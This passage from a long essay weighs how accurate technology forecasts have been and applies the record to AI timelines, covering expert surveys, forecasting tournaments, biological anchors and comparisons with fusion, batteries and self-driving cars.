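If 100 ten-year claims behaved like the forecasts in Mullins's study, about 34 would come true between year 7 and year 13. Mullins's analysts found a date for 56 percent of all the forecasts in their main tests, so perhaps another 22 would come true at some other time. If a lenient panel accepted 14 of the remaining 44 as partly realized, the total would be 70. The 14 is made up, but it is low compared with the Japanese surveys, in which panels rated more than a third of the topics in every survey as partly realized.

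Giving partial credit seems to affect the success rate more than testing the timing does. Only 10 to 28 percent of the Japanese topics were fully realized after about twenty years, and that is lower than Mullins's success rate even though Mullins tested timing and the Japanese figures did not. Kott and Perconti's judges gave partial credit and accepted a prototype, so their 0.76 is high for the same reasons as the 70 percent.

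The meaning of a claim like "70 percent of expert forecasts come true" depends on what counted as coming true. The share of forecasts that came true completely and on time is usually the relevant figure for deciding when to build a factory or change a law. The higher figure, which includes partial or late success, may be more useful for deciding which research to fund, because it shows that most of the predicted directions produced at least some results.

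### Doubts about the whole literature

Muehlhauser, who requested Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, doubted afterwards that anyone can learn much from counting how many long-range forecasts came true. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he wrote that he had looked for a study that scored a large and varied set of such forecasts without serious flaws, but had not found one.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 experts predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes the forecast true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Others are precise but hard to check. To score a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, Mullins's analysts had two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people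 aged 15 and older.

We can learn little from even a well-scored forecast unless we know how confident the forecaster was. A 50 percent success rate is what we should expect from someone who gave each event an even chance, but it means that someone who was 90 percent sure was badly overconfident. The difficulty of the questions also matters, because anyone can get a high score by predicting the obvious. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time or a straight line through past data, but such comparisons rarely exist. He does not find the random guesses used in the studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues a convincing substitute.

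He also doubts that most forecasters had much reason to be accurate. As far as he could find, nobody connected with even the best-known forecasting studies ever went back to check them. None of the studies assigned methods to forecasters at random, so they cannot show that a method caused the better results. It may have been used on easier questions, as the trends in Mullins's study probably were. Past forecasters may also differ too much from present ones for their record to be a good guide, since present forecasters can learn from that record and practice giving accurate probabilities.

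Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids most of these faults. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on political and economic questions with fixed answers, so he knew how well random choices would do. Open Philanthropy points out that the measured decline in accuracy over time was small, although people often cite the work as showing that expert accuracy declines toward chance within five years. On average, the experts' probabilities missed the real frequencies by about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead and about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. Few of the ten-year questions had come due when Tetlock published these results in 2005, and the questions were not about technology.

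These are good reasons to distrust small differences between the success rates and to make only modest adjustments based on them, but they are weaker reasons to ignore the rates altogether. A forecaster has to give a ten-year claim some probability, and a rough count of how often such claims have come true is a better starting point than the speaker's confidence.

### A worked discount for a ten-year claim

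Suppose someone says in 2026 that a technology will arrive in ten years. If the claim is as accurate as Mullins's ten-year forecasts, the technology has a 34 percent chance of arriving between 2033 and 2039. Its chance of arriving by the end of 2036 is a little under 30 percent, because about 56 percent of the events in Mullins's main tests happened at all, and roughly half of those came on or before the predicted date.

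The next step is to adjust for the source. A probability of 34 percent is odds of 16 to 31, or 0.52. In Mullins's study, the odds of success were 1.7 times the overall odds for forecasts based on trends and 0.36 times the overall odds for those based on expert opinion. Because each rate comes from so few documents, it seems wise to make only about half the adjustment by taking the square root of each factor. This gives 1.3 for a claim based on a measured trend and 0.6 for one based on opinion.

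The odds need a similar adjustment for the field. For computing and communications, Albright's 80 percent, compared with 45 percent for the whole list, raises the odds by a factor of about 5. Kott and Perconti's 0.87 for information technologies, compared with 0.76 overall, gives a factor of about 2, which is the more cautious choice. For physical technologies, Kott and Perconti's result gives a factor of about 0.6, and Mullins's result for energy gives about 0.85. A factor of 0.7 lies between the two.

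| Basis of the ten-year claim | Field not considered | Computing and communications | Energy, vehicles and other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not known | 34% | 51% | 27% |
| A measured trend | 40% | 57% | 32% |
| Expert opinion | 24% | 38% | 18% |

If a battery scientist said in 2026 that lithium-air cells would be on sale in ten years, and had no trend to support the date, the table would put the odds of the claim coming true on time at 0.52 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.22, which is an 18 percent chance. Applying the RAND experts' poor record in full, instead of adjusting halfway toward it, would lower the chance to about 12 percent. In either case, the remaining probability covers early arrival, late arrival and no arrival.

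The factors are judgement calls, and multiplying them assumes that source and field affect accuracy independently. They may not, since forecasters in computing have more trends to use. The table is therefore better for distinguishing a 20 percent claim from a 50 percent one than for distinguishing 32 percent from 38 percent.

Better evidence should also take precedence over the table's rates. For a technology with a long price record, such as lithium-ion batteries, Farmer and Lafond's method gives a probability based on how much that price has varied, so a general rate for trend forecasts is unnecessary. If experts in a field have made the same claim before and been wrong, their record is more relevant than the average for all fields. By 2009, experts had spent more than thirty years predicting a way to stop cancer from spreading, usually about 15 years ahead, so another such prediction deserved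 less trust than the table's rate would suggest. Fusion forecasts also deserve less trust because their dates have kept slipping.

Most of the forecasts in these studies came from public bodies and researchers with no product to sell. A claim from a company raising money for a new battery or reactor probably warrants more skepticism, although none of these studies measured how much more.

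## Checking AI's own record of forecasts

People have been predicting dates for human-level AI since 1950, so a forecaster can check how AI forecasts have turned out. Forecasts of fusion power have mostly been too early, while some AI forecasts have been too early and others too late, depending largely on whether people were predicting human-level AI or a particular task.

### Was AI always twenty years away?

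Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether predictions always put AI the same number of years away, as the joke says they do for fusion. They started with 257 predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year with a 50 percent chance if there was one, and the median answer if the prediction reported several experts' opinions. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

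Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts, or from the failed ones. They also rejected the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

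The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", roughly meaning that they relied on an expert's judgement without further reasons. Experts who did give reasons were counted among the non-experts, and five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a reply with the same title, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what his coding meant.

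Armstrong then grouped the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent had predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 percent of futurists, 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else. AI Impacts (2015) found a similar split in a corrected version of the data. Among predictions made since 2000, the median from AI researchers was 18 years later than the median from AGI researchers. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism is weak evidence that it is near.

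The data also overrepresent people who make public statements. A 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie counts as a single prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the other known predictions from before 1980. Most of the computer scientists he surveyed apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

### Broad promises that came too early

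The early public promises were much bolder. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that by 2000 a machine would have a 30 percent chance of passing as human in his conversation test, but no program managed it by then. Armstrong recalled in a talk that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference more or less predicted AGI from a few months' work. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote that AI was imminent. Hall predicted in 2011 that AIs would be replacing scientists and other thinking professionals within a decade, but this had not happened by 2021.

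Sceptics made mistakes too. Nine years after Dartmouth, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI had almost reached the limit of its potential.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, and they can't show that today's forecasts are also too early. Until AGI arrives, every AGI forecast whose date has passed will have been too early, however good the forecasters are. Still, many confident people were wrong by decades, which is a reason to distrust confidence.

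Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on the scoring. His supporters credit him with 86 percent accuracy on a list of 147 predictions, while Luu graded the same list and found 7 percent. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that by 2011 medical progress would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, so it had slipped 18 years in 15 years. But he has kept 2029 as his date for a computer passing the Turing test.

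### Particular tasks in the expert surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers about AGI and 32 narrower milestones. From their answers, it calculates the number of years within which each milestone had an even chance of becoming feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

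| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Year | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 3.0 | 2019 | Missed |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | 2022 | Missed |
| Write simple Python programs from a description and examples | 8.2 | 2024 | Early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 2026 | Early |
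| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | 2050 | Early, since AI now solves much harder problems |
| Choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | 2059 | Partly reached, more than 30 years early |

The milestone in the last row has been only partly reached because it includes choosing which theorems to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). But OpenAI had given the model the problems.

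The largest error was in a later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by 2050. AI solved one in three years, when about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used this hypothesis as an example of a problem for which nobody could predict when a solution would come, though they thought its age hinted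 that a proof was not close.

The table doesn't show that experts usually expect tasks to take too long. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be shown to be too late if the task has already been done, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2050. Fusion forecasts have the opposite problem, because the short, hopeful ones could be checked first.

A fairer test is to score every milestone on the same date. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, did this for all 32 milestones five and a half years after the survey. The experts' probabilities implied that about nine would have been reached by then, and he judged that ten had. Progress in writing text and code was faster than expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower.

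Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Levermore first gave the experts a score of 0.19, then changed it to 0.21 in a revised version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* after reconsidering two milestones. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Both scores are worse, so the experts' dates were about right on average over this short period.

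The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compared expert forecasts for 18 AI tasks with those from the 2016 survey. Experts had moved 15 of the dates later and three earlier. Their forecasts had therefore been slipping for years before the sudden advances in mathematics.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

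| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

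This is the best evidence that good forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, because they gave probabilities in advance on questions with fixed dates. But the four outcomes are not independent, since they all depended on how fast language models improved. Underestimating that one rate would have made forecasters miss all four.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the two groups had expected 0.32 million and 0.60 million, respectively. People who were too cautious about technology in general would not have made both errors. The pattern fits the gap between computing and hardware in older forecasts.

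The tournament doesn't show whose view of AGI to trust. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a forecast that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views about long-term risks.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

More recent forecasts of test scores have been closer to the actual scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

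| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

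The forecasts for mathematics and software were less impressive than they look, because OpenAI had already announced that its o3 model scored 24 percent in mathematics and about 72 percent in software. The forecasters did worst on revenue. Even this optimistic group expected barely half the real figure, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure.

People who expect AGI soon can predict progress on particular tasks too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

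### Will AI write 90 percent of code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, which meant between June and September 2025. He added that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant all code everywhere, the forecast failed, because most programmers were not working that way by September 2025. A more generous reading is that he meant only code at Anthropic, where he could see the trend himself.

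Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 supports the generous reading, but with a later date. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. That was 18 months after the forecast, three to six times as long as Amodei had predicted. Anthropic may have reached 90 percent well before then. In January 2026, a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, already discussed AI companies where AI writes 90 to 95 percent of the code.

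AI's share of a company's code is also a weaker milestone than it sounds, because AI can write nearly all of the code without replacing any of the work engineers used to do. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as in 2024 and AI wrote the rest, AI's share would be about 98 percent. In practice, though, engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

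Mullins's study counts a forecast as correct only if the outcome falls within the range the forecaster gave. By that rule, even the generous reading of the forecast is wrong unless Anthropic reached 90 percent by September 2025. But someone who dismissed the forecast as absurd would have been further from the truth than someone who believed it and allowed for a year's delay.

### What went wrong with biological anchors

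In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed AGI forecast of its time, known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain, and how soon developers could afford it. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. The important quantity is *effective compute*, the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew about 10.7 times a year. Her figures for spending and chip prices were roughly right. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to become 30 percent more efficient each year. Their efficiency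 instead grew by about 200 percent a year, or tripled.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the estimates for AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the time needed to close the gap is

12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

At a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, that takes about 22 years. At 10.7 times a year, it takes about 12, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. The full models gave similar results. Davidson's 2023 version, which also allowed AI to speed up AI research, had a median of 2043. When John Crox reran it with measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

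Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which found gains of about 70 percent a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers would make faster progress on a narrow test than on AGI. Later research found the opposite, because an easy task, such as reaching the ImageNet score used in the study, leaves less room for improvement. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

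Nobody can score her forecast yet, because the 2050s are far away. The rerun date of 2030 doesn't test it either, because that date still depends on her guesses about how much computation AGI needs. But her original model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. Its range of dates was too narrow because she treated uncertain growth rates as fixed numbers.

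### How AGI dates moved

By 2022, Cotra had moved her date to 2040. Other forecasters also moved theirs, though not all at the same time. The table includes a 2019 survey that Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and a forecast by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy from *Timeline of AI timelines*.

| Made in | Forecaster | Date with an even chance | Horizon |
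|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2019 | Survey of AI researchers | 2060 | 41 years |
| 2020 | Cotra's biological anchors | About 2053 | 33 years |
| 2021 | Karnofsky | About 2060 | 39 years |
| 2022 | Survey of AI researchers | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | Survey of AI researchers | 2047 | 24 years |
| Early 2025 | Metaculus, a forecasting website | July 2031 | 6½ years |
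| January 2026 | Metaculus | November 2033 | 8 years |
| November 2026 | Ege Erdil, a researcher | 2040 | 14 years |

The forecasters were not all predicting the same event, so comparing forecasts that share a definition is safer. Respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys predicted when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, while those in the 2019 survey predicted when machines would be able to do all or nearly all the tasks people can do now. Karnofsky was predicting AI that transforms the world, and Erdil was predicting full automation. In the three surveys that share a definition, the predicted date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023. If AGI had stayed 45 years away, as in the fusion joke, the date in the 2023 survey would have been 2068.

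Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier. The title of a 2025 podcast he appeared on, *AGI is still 30 years away*, implied a date of about 2055. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave a median of 2040. Patel, who hosts the podcast, had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

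The expected wait for fusion also became shorter between 2012 and 2022, but only because time passed while the expected date stayed the same. The expected date for AGI has moved earlier.

### Evidence or fashion?

A shrinking horizon supports a forecast only if people changed their minds because of evidence. AI forecasts have followed fashions before. Each generation seems to have settled on its own date. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* noticed that predictions made before the late 1970s clustered around 2000, very few were made from then until about 1994, and later ones clustered between 2015 and 2063.

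The wording of a question can also affect a forecast more than any recent news. In the 2023 survey, researchers who named the year with an even chance of human-level AI put it 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years. Grace and colleagues got a date of 2047 when they asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when they asked about automating all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same. The dates therefore deserve little trust. A change between surveys is more reliable, because both used the same mix of questions.

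The 13-year change came soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which could mean either that researchers learned something or that they got caught up in the excitement. Their dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, but this doesn't necessarily suggest excitement, because most of those tasks were less than ten years away and their dates had little room to move. Including the year that had passed, the wait for a task eight years away would have fallen by about a quarter, which is fairly consistent with the fall of about a third for human-level AI.

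The swings in forecasts since 2025 look more like fashion. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters brought their dates forward early that year, after the first models trained to reason step by step, and pushed them back in the second half. They pushed them back partly because skill at mathematics and code had not carried over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, and partly because more than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which is expensive to repeat. But Epoch AI's index of many test results showed no slowdown, and in February 2026 people shortened their forecasts again after a few new releases. A forecaster who weighs evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. 80,000 Hours thought both swings had probably gone too far.

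Metaculus moved its date by 28 months in about a year, so a change of two or three years in a forecast is probably weak evidence about AI. The move from around 2060 to the 2030s or 2040s is too large to dismiss that way. Good forecasters gave low probabilities to test results that AI then achieved, effective compute grew much faster than Cotra assumed, and AI solved problems in mathematics decades before researchers expected. These are reasons to move a date earlier, although they come mainly from tasks where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Robotics has progressed more slowly, which is a reason to move the date less if the definition of AGI includes physical work.

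The tournament will provide another test in 2030. One of its questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

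## Applying fusion, batteries and self-driving cars to AI timelines

AI forecasters have predicted some advances too early and others too late, so their record doesn't show whether AGI will turn out like fusion, batteries or self-driving cars. People who use these comparisons also make claims about AI that readers can check, and some of those claims are out of date as of late 2026.

### Is AGI further away than fusion?

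One participant in the online debate estimated that AGI was at least as far away as commercial fusion. They assumed that a technology with known laws, an agreed design and a large budget should arrive before one with none of these.

One critic replied that scientists do not agree that tokamaks will ever supply practically useful energy. The participant answered that roughly 99 percent of people who have studied fusion think current technology could produce a tokamak with a Q above 1. Both can be right because they are describing different milestones, but the original claim was about commercial fusion, the harder of the two.

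The same critic thought it unfair to compare the cost of building ITER with the cost of training a single AI model. A fairer comparison would count everything AI researchers spend on chips over the years that ITER takes to build. By that measure, AI now has far more money than fusion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI computing at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while Gilinsky's total for all American fusion research is $35 billion. The leading AI developers use less than half of that computing power, but even a small share of the spending on it would exceed any fusion budget.

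Another reply argued that AI should come before fusion if fusion keeps proving harder than experts expect and AI keeps proving easier. The participant objected that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. AI's record supports both views, since the broad predictions were too optimistic and many forecasts for particular tasks were too pessimistic. The pessimistic forecasts seem more relevant now because they concern the kind of system that companies are still improving.

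The participant cared most about theory. Physicists can use the known laws of fusion to rule out designs and to calculate what a new machine should do, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. But knowing how to build something doesn't mean that anyone will. One reply gave the example of Hitler's planned railway between European cities, with rails three meters apart, which needed no dramatic new technology but was never built. Engineers can also make progress without a theory. The podcaster Patel (2026) points out in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the past fifteen years of progress in AI required little new theory. The lack of a theory is therefore a good reason to be unsure when AGI will arrive, but only weak evidence that it will arrive late.

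### How research differs in the two fields

An attempt costs far less in AI than in fusion. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that training Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025). ITER's estimated cost is several hundred times as much. The training figure probably leaves out most salaries and failed experiments, and Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger. Even so, an AI company can afford many attempts, while the world's governments are sharing the cost of one ITER.

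AI researchers also learn from their attempts sooner than fusion researchers do. OpenAI has published measurements of 13 models it trained between 2022 and 2026, or about one every four months. ITER's members expect to start their fusion reactor 28 years after founding the project.

Partial success is worth much more in AI than in fusion. A tokamak with a Q of 0.67 produces nothing to sell, so governments have to pay for the next one. AI systems far short of AGI already bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, and their developers use them to build better systems. METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic studying this effect. By Patel's account, it concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in research.

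That conclusion is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later.

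AI probably speeds up overall AI progress less than it speeds up coding. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast, but sped up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress. Fusion has no real equivalent to even this smaller speedup, because a half-successful reactor does little to help design the next one.

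The effort going into AI has also grown quickly. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and by May 2026 the world had computing power equal to about 20 million of its H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. American fusion research, by contrast, stagnated for two decades after the budget cuts. AI can't keep growing at this rate indefinitely, though. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic and OpenAI can expand for a few more years by taking a larger share of existing computing power, but that further growth would then require a transformation of the economy.

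These differences make fusion a poor guide to how fast AI researchers can test ideas. The best defense of the comparison is that the differences don't show how many ideas are still missing. In 1997 physicists knew that JET had reached two-thirds of a Q of 1, but nobody can give a similar figure for AI's progress toward AGI.

### Do AI measurements behave like battery prices?

Comparing AI with batteries requires a measure of AI that improves steadily, as the price of lithium-ion cells did for three decades. There are several candidates, and the newest data come from AI companies.

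Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. If p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −log(p)

A model's loss is lower when its predictions are better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's losses after OpenAI had published its own. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

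Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If some ability requires a further fall of 0.3, it would take almost 14 years at the old rate and less than two at the new rate. The choice of years affects this estimate even more than it affected battery learning rates.

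The change may also be partly a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Loss also leaves out much of what people mean by progress. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. In roughly the same period, AI went from struggling with high-school mathematics contests to winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of that improvement came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

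*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports the same gap in Kaplan's data. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Each comparison stays within one company because the companies measured loss on different texts.

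Computing power is no more reliable as a measure. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that the very largest models could still have used more. Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress and, according to Radar Digital, argues that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do. Cotra's biological anchors were wrong mainly because they underestimated algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs today would repeat the mistake.

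Scores on tests of ability come closer to what a forecaster wants, and they have also begun rising faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many tests began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well straight lines and other curves predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributes the change to reasoning models. Battery chemists also relied on a series of new materials to keep energy per kilogram rising, but the resulting trend happened to be much smoother.

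METR's *time horizon* is probably the best-known of these measures. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Over eight months of progress in two* starts from a horizon of 87 hours in spring 2026 and supposes that it doubles every month. After seven months it would be 87 × 2⁷, or 11,136 hours, more than five years of full-time work. If the horizon doubled every four months instead, it would reach only about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, in the same period. The article warns against expecting a constant rate. METR's older set of tasks can no longer show which rate is right, because the best models complete nearly all of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

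### No measurement marks AGI

The battery forecast worked because $60 per kilowatt-hour is a point on a scale that analysts already use. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same change in temperature, but an extra point on an AI test may reflect a small improvement or a very large one. Test scores that rise in a straight line therefore need not mean steady progress in ability.

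Loss has the same defect. When OpenAI released its data, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, but he concedes that nobody knows how low loss can go and that it is detached from practical tests. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that a developer could manipulate loss. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it would give zero probability to words containing that letter.

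Optimists can reply that they don't need an exact threshold if progress is fast enough. Anyone who expects AI to improve as much in one year as it did between GPT-3 and GPT-6 can be very wrong about the threshold for AGI and still predict the right decade. This is a good reply as long as the pace holds, but the measurements show that the pace has changed abruptly at least once. The battery record is a reason to expect AI to keep improving, but it can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

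### What happened to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than fusion or batteries because they are an application of AI. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometers on a public freeway at 90 kilometers per hour. Waymo began running cars with nobody inside on public roads in Phoenix 30 years later.

The early promise was a car that a family could own and send anywhere. Companies have instead built taxi services that operate in particular cities. People now use "self-driving car" for these services, which makes the milestone easier to reach than the one originally promised.

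On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated forecasts and promised to score them every year until 2050. He expected the first driverless taxi service in a major American city no earlier than 2022, services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and services in 50 of the 100 largest no earlier than 2028. By his reasoning, a technology that nobody has shown in a laboratory is a very long way off, and one that exists only as a prototype, as driverless cars did in 2018, is still a long way off. Improvements to a technology that companies already sell widely may come fairly soon. Brooks put fusion among the really hard problems and doubted that many people would believe any date for it.

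He also expected people to adopt new technology slowly even when it works. In 1996 engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, because the old one was running out of addresses. IPv6 faced no technical obstacle, but in 2014 the old system still carried 99 percent of traffic.

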